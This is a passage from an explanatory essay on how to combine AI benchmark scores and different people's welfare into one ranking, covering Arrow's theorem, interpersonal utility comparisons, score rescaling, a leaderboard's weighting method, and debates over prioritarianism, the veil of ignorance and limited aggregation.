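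**A decisive group can always shrink.** After system A's improvement on Swahili health questions in the running example, coding ranks the systems A, B, C, office documents ranks them B, C, A, and health ranks them C, A, B. Suppose coding and office documents together are decisive. Both put B above C, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts A above C, it agrees with coding alone on that pair, because the other two voters put C above A. If it does not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. The overall ranking then agrees with office documents alone on that pair, because the other two voters put A above B. Either way, the overall ranking follows one voter against all the others on one pair, and by the previous step that voter is decisive on every pair.

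By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. If they are split into two groups, one of the two is decisive, and the same is true each time a decisive group is split. With 1,000 voters, halving the decisive group at most ten times leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

Mathematicians call the resulting family of decisive groups an ultrafilter. It contains the group of all voters but not the empty group, and any group that includes a decisive group is itself decisive. The overlap of two decisive groups is decisive as well. Whenever the voters divide into two groups, exactly one of them is decisive. (Two decisive groups must share a member, since otherwise they could demand opposite results and both would have to win.)

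### Elections with infinitely many voters

If there are infinitely many voters, the splitting need not end. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that some rules for infinite electorates meet all of Arrow's other requirements without a dictator. In *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, Kirman and Sondermann (1972) then showed that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter under any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence. The rule has a dictator exactly when some single voter is decisive, and an ultrafilter with no such voter is called free.

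Alexander's method uses an infinite list of environments and a free ultrafilter on it, which determines which groups of environments are decisive. Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a decisive group. Any two agents can be compared, the results are never circular, and adding a third agent never changes the order of the first two. With a finite list of tests, no rule based on rankings alone can achieve all this unless a single test's ranking always prevails.

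But nobody can write down a free ultrafilter on such a list. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, explains that the standard axioms of set theory do not prove that free ultrafilters exist without a further assumption, such as the axiom of choice. That axiom allows infinitely many selections with no rule for making them.

Mihara, in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete non-dictatorial rule for an infinite list of voters, but working out its verdicts requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can. In Mihara's setting, the only groups of voters that count are those a computer program can pick out. Eastaugh reports that even there, computing any non-dictatorial rule would require solving the halting problem, the task of telling for every program whether it will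 eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no computer can do.

Even if an evaluator had an oracle, the rule would be useless with finitely many tests. No finite set of tests is decisive under a free ultrafilter, because repeatedly splitting a decisive finite set would leave a single decisive test, which a free ultrafilter rules out. The set of tests that nobody has run is therefore always decisive. If A beat B on a million tests and lost on every other possible test, B would be the overall winner, so under this rule a million wins are no evidence for A.

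The absence of a dictator also does not stop one group of voters from deciding the result. Alexander considers a "team" agent that acts as A if the first number it observes is even and as B if it is odd. He proves that the team ties exactly with one of its members rather than falling somewhere between them. Either the environments that start with an even number are decisive or those that start with an odd number are, and the other half could change all their votes without affecting the result. The same holds for any division into finitely many groups. If an infinite population of voters were sorted into 1,000 language groups, the speakers of one language would settle every question on which they agreed, however the other 999 groups voted.

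None of this refutes Alexander, who calls the method purely theoretical, notes that it breaks down with finitely many environments, and uses it mainly to prove theorems about how agents compare. Alexander also describes the ultrafilter as a convenient container for many choices, such as how much risk is acceptable and how much early rewards should count relative to late ones. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, so choosing one still involves deciding what matters, but in a form that nobody can inspect.

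An evaluator who can run only finitely many tasks does much better with explicit weights, even when the supply of tasks is endless. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments, with a computable measure of complexity in place of K. More generally, if someone specifies how often each kind of task should come up, an evaluator can draw tasks at random in those proportions and estimate the overall average. With 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many tasks exist. Anyone can see the proportions and argue for different ones. But the average still requires a common scale, which Legg and Hutter create by capping the total reward in every environment at 1. The cap keeps scores within the same range, but it doesn't show that full marks in one environment are worth as much as full marks in another.

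## Putting different people's gains on one scale

When the voters are people, using a common scale means weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Economists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether this is possible.

### The dispute over comparing people

Even Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism (the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total happiness), doubted that different people's happiness could be added up. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". The economist William Stanley Jevons explained that if one person felt every feeling exactly a thousand times more strongly than another, the two would still make the same choices, so nobody could tell.

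The best-known sceptic is Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) describes this as the orthodox view in economics, and Arrow shared it. According to *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins thought economists could still address policy with only one ethical assumption, that people in similar circumstances have an "equal capacity for satisfaction". Economics cannot prove this, but a democrat would probably accept it. On this view, averaging users' ratings reflects a reasonable decision to treat users as equals, rather than a measurement.

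In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued that people compare each other's welfare by imagining themselves in each other's positions. To judge whether a blind user gains more from a tool that describes images than a programmer gains from faster code completion, we imagine being each of them in turn, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi thought this was more than guesswork, because tastes have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and anyone shaped by the same causes would react in much the same way. To be impartial, we then imagine having an equal chance of being either person.

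Economists use a number called utility for how well an outcome serves a person. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) accepts that psychology can roughly explain how people come to have their preferences. But he argues that comparing two people's satisfaction would require a law connecting each set of preferences to some common measure, and he sees no possible evidence for such a law. Narens and Luce (1983) note that people who know each other well increasingly agree about whose preference is stronger, but argue that this is probably a poor reason to believe that their utilities are comparable. Some economists, including Ng (1997), defend such comparisons.

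List takes a middle position that seems right. The evidence is never enough to establish a single correct comparison between people's utilities. Translation has the same problem, because a foreigner's behaviour never quite shows whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". People translate anyway, using conventions to settle what the evidence leaves open. Similarly, we can choose an observable stand-in for utility and use it for everyone. An evaluator of AI systems might use minutes saved, for example, or how consistently a person picks one answer over another. Critics can then challenge the choice of stand-in, which is easier than challenging an average reported without one.

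The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that comparisons can be useful without being exact. If Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, we can still say that the fire reduced the total welfare of the Romans, because no plausible scale makes Nero's pleasure outweigh everyone else's suffering. Sen called this partial comparability. The method is to consider every plausible way of weighing one person's gains against another's and keep only the verdicts that hold under every one.

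In the running example, C has the best plain average, one point ahead of B. Suppose a point on each of the three tasks may be worth somewhat more or less than one common unit, and these values can vary separately.

| How far a point's value may vary | Verdicts that hold throughout |
|---|---|
| 2% either way | C beats B, and B beats A |
| 5% either way | C beats both A and B |
| 10% either way | C beats B |
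| 20% either way | None |

Judging C the best therefore requires knowing the exchange rates between tasks to within a few per cent, and nobody knows them that well. The method is most useful when one system has a large lead.

### Setting everyone's best to 1 and worst to 0

Another proposal gives each person's most preferred outcome a utility of 1 and their least preferred a utility of 0. Supporters usually defend this zero-one rule as fair because everybody's scale has the same length. Hausman argues instead that if welfare is simply the satisfaction of preferences, two people who both have their worst outcome must be equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied. By the same reasoning, two people who both have their best outcome must be equally well off. The rule needs utilities that show the size of each person's gains and have upper and lower limits. Where those exist,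 Hausman thinks the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare different people's welfare.

But the zero-one rule gives strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes one person who is happy with cheap food and another who finds only caviar satisfactory. If each gets what they want, they are equally well off under the rule, although one costs far more to please. Hausman's scale also covers everything a person has imagined, so people who are good at imagining bliss are rated worse off. Hausman concludes that we should stop identifying welfare with the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in a reply also called *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996), disputes that the zero-one rule is the only option and argues that Hausman's standard would also count against other plausible theories of welfare.

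For AI systems, the caviar problem arises because users have different expectations. One user may be delighted with any correct answer, while another is satisfied only with publishable prose. Under the zero-one rule, moving either user from their worst outcome to their best counts as equally good, even if the first needed medical advice and the second wanted a better birthday speech.

### What each rule has to compare

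Aggregation rules differ in how much comparison between people they need. An evaluator might compare levels (whether one voter is worse off than another), units (whether one voter's gain is as large as another's), or positions relative to a zero point that means the same for everyone.

| Rule | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | Comparable levels |
| Sum or average | Comparable units |
| Number of voters below an acceptable minimum | A minimum with the same meaning for every voter |
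| Geometric mean | A true zero on each voter's scale, but no common unit |
| Sum with extra weight for the worse off | Comparable levels and units, and a true zero |

Each kind of comparison is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but it leaves few rules to choose from. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) lists the rules that meet Arrow's other requirements and treat all voters alike. The evaluator must use the sum of the scores if only units are comparable, and either the lowest or the highest score if only levels are.

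Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when we know the size of each voter's gains (cardinal utility) but can't compare gains between voters because each voter has a separate scale (discussed in Baccelli, 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

To see why, suppose A leads B on coding, 80 to 60. If no scale for coding is more correct than any other, an evaluator may divide every coding score by 20 and add 57, which turns these two scores into 61 and 60. Multiplying every score by 50 instead would make the lead 1,000 points. Rescaling preserves only the order of the scores and the ratios between their gaps, so A's lead over B on coding is always twice B's lead over C. But using that ratio to judge A against B would mean looking at C, which independence forbids. The evaluator is left with the order of A and B on each task, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

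One can also escape by giving up independence, as the Borda count does, and letting other options affect the verdict between two. Baccelli argues that this is less of an alternative to comparing people than it looks, because it brings in such comparisons too. The Borda count, for instance, treats a move up one place on one person's list as equal to a move up one place on another's.

Sen's result reappears in machine learning. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, considers a learning algorithm that must choose one model by comparing models' error rates in several environments, such as hospitals, groups of people or mobile phones. Muandet applies Arrow's requirements, treating environments as the voters, and adds that rescaling the errors in any one environment alone must not change the choice. With three or more environments, no algorithm meets all these conditions.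 An algorithm that meets every condition except the ban on dictators minimises the error in one environment and ignores the rest.

AI systems can still learn from many environments at once. Developers routinely add up the errors, sometimes with weights, and minimise the total. That violates the rescaling condition, because it treats a unit of error in one hospital as equal to a unit of error in another. Muandet doubts that we always know enough to do this, and asks whether a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 would improve care as much at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore as at Siriraj Hospital in Thailand. The same measured drop in error could save more lives in one than in the other.

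Muandet suggests relaxing the rescaling condition when different people's gains can be compared. That is not quite enough under Muandet's version of the conditions, because the independence condition already allows the algorithm to use only the order of the errors. An algorithm that adds up errors violates both the rescaling and independence conditions.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi gave the most famous argument for adding utilities in 1955. It uses a scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s, on which a person's utility for a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has three conditions. Each person ranks gambles in a way that fits such a scale, society's ranking fits one too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Society's utility W must then be a weighted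 sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If society also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, every weight can be positive.

By the third condition, society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the midpoint between their utilities for those outcomes, and it must do the same for society. The function from individual utilities to society's utility therefore always turns midpoints into midpoints, so it cannot curve and must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

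The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and they mean nothing until someone has fixed the units. Suppose that a new system raises Amina's utility by 10 and lowers Ben's by 15. With weights of one half each, society loses 2.5. Now record Amina's utility in units half as large, so that her gain is 20. If the weights stay equal, society gains 2.5, although the system's effects on Amina and Ben are the same as before. Restoring the original answer requires halving Amina's weight to one quarter, which makes the total 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. Doubling the numbers on a person's scale and halving their weight always cancel out, so an instruction to count everyone equally is incomplete unless it also fixes the units.

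Critics, including Sen and the economist John Weymark, also question whether these utilities measure welfare. The utilities come from choices between gambles, so they reflect people's attitudes to risk. The theorem shows that society's ranking can be written as a sum, but showing that the numbers in the sum are amounts of welfare takes a further argument.

### Rescaling the three systems

Test-makers face the same problem with units and often rescale scores to deal with it. Here are four ways to combine the running example's scores, all with equal weights.

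| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 60 | 60.3 | 61.3 | C |
| Geometric mean | 57.7 | 60.2 | 60.7 | C |
| Each task rescaled from 0 to 1, then added | 1 | 1.83 | 1.67 | B |
| Distance from each task's mean, divided by its standard deviation, then added | −1.22 | 0.80 | 0.42 | B |

The third method, range normalisation, gives the worst system on each task 0 and the best 1. Office documents, where the scores run only from 60 to 66, decide the result. B gets 1 there, C gets 0.67 and A gets 0, so B's two-point lead over C counts for as much as a ten-point lead on the health questions. This is equivalent to weighting the raw scores 71% for office documents and 14% for each of the other two tasks. Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, gives almost the same weights.

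The case for both methods is that they give every voter a similar influence. The raw average weights office documents, coding and health questions equally, but office documents can move one system relative to another by at most two points, while coding and health questions can each move it by ten. Rescaling also makes sense when people use a rating scale differently. A user who rates answers anywhere from 1 to 10 has far more influence on the average than one who always stays between 6 and 8, though the difference may only reflect how they use the scale. The standard deviation has the further advantage of using every system's score, while the range depends only on the best and the worst.

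But sometimes a small spread in scores means that little is at stake. If all three systems handle office documents about equally well, it hardly matters which one an office worker gets, so office documents seem a poor basis for choosing the winner. The spread may also be mostly due to chance. On a test with 100 pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 65% has a standard error of nearly five points, so a spread of six points could easily be noise.

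Both methods also break independence. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth system, which scores 50 on coding, 40 on office documents and 40 on health questions. Every other system dominates it, so nobody would choose it. But adding it widens the range on office documents from 6 points to 26, and C now beats B by 1.92 to 1.83. Dividing by the standard deviation also puts C first. A company could therefore make C win by entering a bad system.

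The geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product, has a different justification. Philip Fleming and John Wallace gave it in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a 1986 paper about measuring computer speed. Engineers often divided each computer's results by those of a reference machine and then averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed that the ranking could depend on which machine was the reference. The ranking of the three AI systems also depends on the choice of reference.

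| Reference system | Average ratio for A | Average ratio for B | Average ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| C | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1 |

C ranks first when A is the reference, and A ranks first when C is the reference. With the geometric mean, C is 5.3% ahead of A whichever system is the reference. Multiplying all the scores on one task by the same number doesn't change the ranking either, so the tasks don't need a common unit.

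However, the geometric mean requires a true zero, because it treats a rise from 40 to 44 as equal to a rise from 80 to 88. That makes sense for speed. Success rates are more awkward, because one can report the same results as failure rates. A's failure rates are 20%, 40% and 60%, and their geometric mean is 36.3%, compared with 37.8% for C and 39.4% for B. Lower is better, so A now ranks first, and B, which was second on success rates, ranks last. A plain average gives the same ranking either way. A single score of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. The geometric mean therefore suits measurements such as speed much better than percentages.

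### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how such choices are made for one widely followed leaderboard. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four categories, and each category gets 25% of the weight.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
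| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index is mostly in English, and the company reports results in other languages, including Swahili, separately. The health questions in the running example would therefore barely affect the index.

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. In this test, systems carry out tasks from simulated business projects, and the rating combines head-to-head judgments of their work with the share of rubric items they meet. Elo ratings come from chess and are Bradley–Terry scores in different units. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Such ratings have no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis has to choose a range before it can combine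 them with percentages. It uses

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The scale gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, a rating of 1,000, which converts to 0.25.

An extra 100 Elo points therefore raises the converted score by 0.05. At a weight of 15%, this adds 0.75 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. To gain as much from HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10%, a system has to answer another 7.5% of the questions correctly. Winning 64% of comparisons instead of 50% is thus worth as much in the index as answering 75 more questions correctly out of 1,000. That ratio may be sensible, but it depends as much on the number 2,000 in the formula as on the published weights.

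Suppose one system leads another by 200 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, trails it by 20 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and ties with it on everything else. It gains 1.5 index points and loses 2, so it comes second. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the system would gain 3 points and come first. As in Harsanyi's theorem, changing the scale is equivalent to changing the weight, so halving the divisor has the same effect on the gap as doubling the test's weight from 15% to 30% and leaving the other weights alone. The 500 matters much less, because changing it would move every system's score by the same amount unless a rating fell outside the range.

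Artificial Analysis keeps the range fixed and freezes each system's rating when it joins the index. This avoids the problem with the fourth system above, since adding a bad system cannot change the scale. But the company says it may update the range as systems improve, and an update would change how much AA-Briefcase counts even if its published weight stayed at 15%.

Percentages are not automatically comparable either. GDP.pdf tests whether systems can work with long professional documents, and a system passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a system that met 95% of them, with random misses, would pass only about half the tasks. AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine work across business software, gives credit for the share of objectives completed, as long as the system does nothing forbidden, so completing 95% of them would earn a score of 95%.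 Both tests have a weight of 5%, even though a percentage point represents a different change in performance on each.

### Comparability as a common unit

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) sets out exactly what would make different people's utilities comparable. It treats this as a matter of measurement. Two people's utilities are comparable if they are expressed in a common unit, just as two lengths are comparable if both are in metres.

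The unit is a way of changing outcomes. Write φₜ(x) for the outcome x after a change of size t, such as t extra hours of free time for everyone. A change of zero must leave x as it was, and making a change of size t and then one of size s must have the same effect as a single change of size t + s. Such a change is a unit for a person's utility u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every outcome x and every feasible t. In other words, the same amount of change always adds the same amount of utility, wherever the person starts. A group's utilities are comparable if one kind of change is a unit for all of them.

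Caradonna and Raines prove that an evaluator must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities if the evaluator uses only comparisons in the common unit, treats everyone alike, never goes against a preference that nobody opposes, and respects independence. Earlier economists proved similar theorems by assuming that units were comparable. Caradonna and Raines add a definition of what that assumption means and a way to test it.

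The test checks whether, at each outcome, some small change raises everyone's utility at a rate of exactly 1. Formally, each person's gradient lists how fast their utility rises with each feature of the outcome, and no combination of the gradients with coefficients that add up to 1 may equal zero. The test also assumes that the number of independent gradients is the same at every outcome. If one person's utility is always twice another's, the test fails, because any change that adds one unit for the first person adds half a unit for the second.

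Under this definition, each method in the previous table assumes that a particular change in scores helps every voter equally. For an average of raw scores, that change is one extra point on each task. For the geometric mean, it is the same percentage increase in each score, and for range normalisation, it is the same fraction of the gap between the worst and best systems on each task. None of these assumptions is obviously right, but they are specific enough to argue about. An evaluator could ask, for instance, whether going from 40 to 41 on health questions does as much good as going from 80 to 81 on coding.

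Caradonna and Raines find the same pattern among economists' rules for gambles over money. Harsanyi's weighted sum, range normalisation and the Nash product are all sums of comparable utilities in different units. The Nash product multiplies people's gains over their worst outcome, much as the geometric mean multiplies scores. If people's preferences are varied enough, these three rules and certain mixtures of them are the only ones that use a common unit. This result excludes most ways of converting preferences into numbers, but it leaves a choice of units, which can change the winner.

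Caradonna and Raines show that money may not put different people's gains on one scale. In their example, three households have budgets of 1, 1 and 2 and spend 20%, 50% and 80% of them on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If it converts each household's loss into money at a fixed set of prices and adds up the results, taxing the second good does less harm, 1.31 against 1.55. But these money measures have no common unit. If the unit is instead the same percentage increase in everything a household consumes, taxing the first good does less harm, 0.65 against 0.88. Putting a dollar value on every task in a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the total measures benefit in a common unit.

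Sometimes no common unit exists. Suppose a developer can change only the length of an AI system's answers and how cautious they are, and two users want exactly opposite things on both. No change helps both users, so no change can add one unit of utility for each. If the developer can also improve accuracy, which both users want, a common unit can exist, and usually many do. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that any of these units measures what people feel, and they leave the choice among them to further economic or moral argument.

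## Deciding how far gains to many can outweigh losses to a few

Even if everyone accepted one unit and one zero point, so that a score of 40 meant the same level of benefit for every user, someone would still have to decide how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. In the running example, replacing B with C takes 10 points from coding and 2 from office documents, and adds 15 to Swahili health questions. The total rises by 3, but the coders now score 50, lower than anyone scored under B. People disagree about how much that matters.

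### Sum, priority and maximin

Utilitarians count a point the same whoever gets it, while maximin is the lowest-score rule applied to people's welfare. Prioritarians add up benefits, as utilitarians do, but count a benefit for more the worse off its recipient is. Economists often express the strength of this priority with a single number, e, for aversion to inequality:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−e) / (1 − e)

Here uᵢ is voter i's score, and the option with the highest W wins. At e = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W is the sum of the logarithms of the scores instead. An extra point for a voter with score u adds about u^(−e) to W. A point for a voter at 40 therefore counts as much as a point for a voter at 80 when e is 0, twice as much when e is 1, four times as much when e is 2 and eight times as much when e is 3. As e grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin's.

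The values of W are hard to interpret, so the table converts each one into the score that would give the same W if all three voters had that score.

| e | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 60 | 60.3 | 61.3 | C |
| 1 | 57.7 | 60.2 | 60.7 | C |
| 2 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 60.1 | C |
| 3 | 53.2 | 59.8 | 59.5 | B |
| Maximin | 40 | 55 | 50 | B |

C loses its lead when e reaches about 2.2. Two people can therefore disagree about the winner only because one values a point at 40 four times as much as a point at 80 and the other values it five times as much. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement.

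*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different family of rules, the generalised Gini welfare function, for AI systems that pursue several objectives at once. The function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights. With weights of one half, one third and one sixth, B ranks first with 58.5, ahead of C with 58 and A with 53.3. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the lowest score gives maximin. Adding ten points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so these rules don't need a true zero, unlike the formula with e.

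All these rules were meant to be applied to people's welfare, and a low score doesn't always mean a bad life. The coders who get 50 from C may earn ten times as much as the patients who get 55 from B. If so, a prioritarian might prefer C, even though the formula picks B at e = 3.

A hypothetical assistant saves each of its 10 million users a minute a day, but every year its medical advice kills ten of them, who would otherwise have lived another 50 years. Each death loses as many minutes as 72,000 users save in a year. There are a million users for each death, so the total gain outweighs the total loss unless a minute saved is worth less than about 7% of a minute of life.

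To apply the formula with e, we set a full life at a level of 70 and a life cut short at 10. We don't use zero for the short life because, when e is 1 or more, the formula treats zero as infinitely bad, so a single death would outweigh any gain. The number of users needed to outweigh one death rises from 72,000 at e = 0 to 163,000 at e = 1, 504,000 at e = 2 and 2 million at e = 3. The assistant passes at e = 2 and fails at e = 3, but with 21 million users and the same ten deaths it would pass at e = 3 too. Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number of saved minutes needed to justify a death, but some number is always enough.

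The assistant is unacceptable under maximin because the lowest level falls from 70 to 10. But maximin protects the victims only when nobody else is worse off than they are. If one other user is already at 5 and the assistant raises that user's level even slightly, the assistant becomes acceptable, however many people fall to 10.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used the same thought experiment to defend opposite rules. In it, people choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that this prevents them from favouring themselves.

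Harsanyi imagines a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. A rational chooser in that position picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the whole group. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem leaves each person's weight open, and that this argument makes the weights equal.

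In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that the choosers should make the worst position as good as possible, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities, they are choosing for their whole lives, and some positions might be intolerable. He applied this to goods such as income and opportunity, rather than to happiness. Someone who might turn out to be a coder, an office worker or a Swahili-speaking patient would choose C by Harsanyi's reasoning and B by Rawls's.

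Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin. A New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way. This is a good objection to maximin as a rule for everyday decisions, but Rawls meant maximin for the basic institutions of a society. A chatbot that drafts birthday speeches is clearly not such an institution, though a system that decides who receives welfare payments comes closer.

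Perhaps the choosers could accept equal probabilities but still be cautious, with e measuring their caution. They would then choose C if e is at most about 2.2, and B if it is higher. Harsanyi would object that this counts caution twice, because his utilities already include each person's caution. The objection is a serious one when the scores are utilities of that kind, but benchmark scores are not.

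To a user choosing behind the veil of ignorance, the assistant offers about six hours a year in return for a one-in-a-million annual risk of death. Many people would accept that risk, which is roughly that of driving a few hundred miles. Strict maximin would rule it out, as it would rule out the flight to Chicago.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel has proposed using the veil of ignorance to select general principles for AI instead of judging cases one by one. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* supports this partly because the public can understand and criticise a principle more easily than a dataset of separate choices.

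### Objections to adding up small benefits

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek objected to adding up different people's suffering. He argued that fifty people's mild headaches do not add up to one person's terrible headache, because nobody feels the total. On this view, the 10 million minutes that the assistant saves each day should not be counted as a 19-year benefit, because no user gets more than one of those minutes.

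Taurek accepted that if a drug can save either one stranger or five others, the larger number is no reason to save the five, and he would toss a coin. An evaluator who agreed would have no reason to prefer an assistant that kills one user to one that kills ten different users. Most people find that much harder to believe than the claim that no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

T. M. Scanlon's objection is less sweeping. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody, and that each objection must come from a single person's point of view. In his best-known example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. No viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is nearly as strong as Jones's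 complaint about the shocks, so we should rescue him however many people are watching.

The assistant's victims seem to be in Jones's position, but nobody knows in advance who they will be. Before the launch, every user faces the same tiny risk and the same small gain, and each might accept the risk for the gain, but afterwards ten people have lost everything. Philosophers disagree about whether objections should depend on people's prospects beforehand or on what happens to them. If only prospects matter, a named person gets far more protection than an unknown one who is just as certain to die, which seems arbitrary. If only outcomes matter, it is hard to justify ordinary activities such as road transport, which predictably kill somebody.

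Some users can still have a strong objection based on their prospects when the risk is uneven. Suppose all ten deaths occur among 10,000 users with a rare illness. Each of them faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of death every year in return for the same six hours, and could reasonably reject that deal. The average risk across all users is still one in a million, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would miss their objection.

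### Counting only claims that are strong enough

Scanlon suggested that the number of people facing a smaller harm should matter when that harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Many cases of paralysis might then outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. Philosophers call this limited aggregation, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) gave it a precise form.

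Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, compares this view with its rivals and reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents were asked whether there is any number of people whom one should cure of a lesser condition instead of saving one young adult's life.

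| View | Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death? | Enough one-day headaches outweigh a death? | Respondents who gave these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or priority | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| Maximin | No | No | 31.2% |
| Limited aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |

Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, because those interested in the question were more likely to answer. The responses still show that limited aggregation appeals to people beyond the few who defend it in print.

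Voorhoeve also proposes a test for which claims count. A weaker claim counts against a stranger's stronger one if the person who has it, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly put their own claim first. For example, you may use your own medicine to avoid paraplegia even if a stranger will die without it, but not to avoid a headache.

By this test, the minutes that the assistant saves don't count against the ten deaths, because nobody may let a stranger die to save a minute a day. Larger benefits would count, so the assistant might still pass if its advice also led thousands of users to get treatment that prevented paralysis. An evaluator would need to know how much each user benefits, which a total of minutes doesn't show.

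The view has trouble with consistency. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) supposes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and that saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment, but that mild impairment is not relevant to death. One hundred mild impairments then outweigh ten severe ones, ten severe ones outweigh one death, and one death outweighs one hundred mild impairments. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle. The view also violates independence, because the presence of a dying person changes the choice between the two impaired groups.

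Defenders of limited aggregation reply that attending to mild impairments instead would disrespect the dying person, whose presence therefore does change the situation. Tomlin finds this convincing. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems the circle causes.

Another response is to leave some comparisons undecided. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends this for AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. Such a system could, for example, ask a human when it cannot rank two outcomes. Eckersley proves that leaving only one comparison in a circle undecided is never enough. In Tomlin's example, if mild impairments beat severe ones and severe ones beat death, then mild impairments beat death. The first two comparisons settle the third, so at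 least two of the three must be left undecided.

Tomlin's own objections concern groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose that ten severe impairments only just outweigh one death. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion people with mild impairments to the other side. If a claim counts only when it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the opposite side, the one added claim counts because it is compared with a severe impairment, while the billion are ignored because they are compared with a death. The one added claim can therefore tip the decision towards the smaller group.

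Comparing every claim with the strongest one on either side avoids this, but it has another odd result: adding an urgent case to a group can make the group less worth saving. A lifeboat is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment instead of ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learn that the group of 100 also includes someone who is dying. Next to a death, the mild impairments no longer count, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the boat has to turn round.

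Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends limited aggregation in response to such criticism. But the users of any large AI system are a mixed group of this kind, so Tomlin's cases are a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the view into a formula. The view works better as a warning against justifying a grave harm by adding up only trivial gains.

### Whether combined preferences are the right goal

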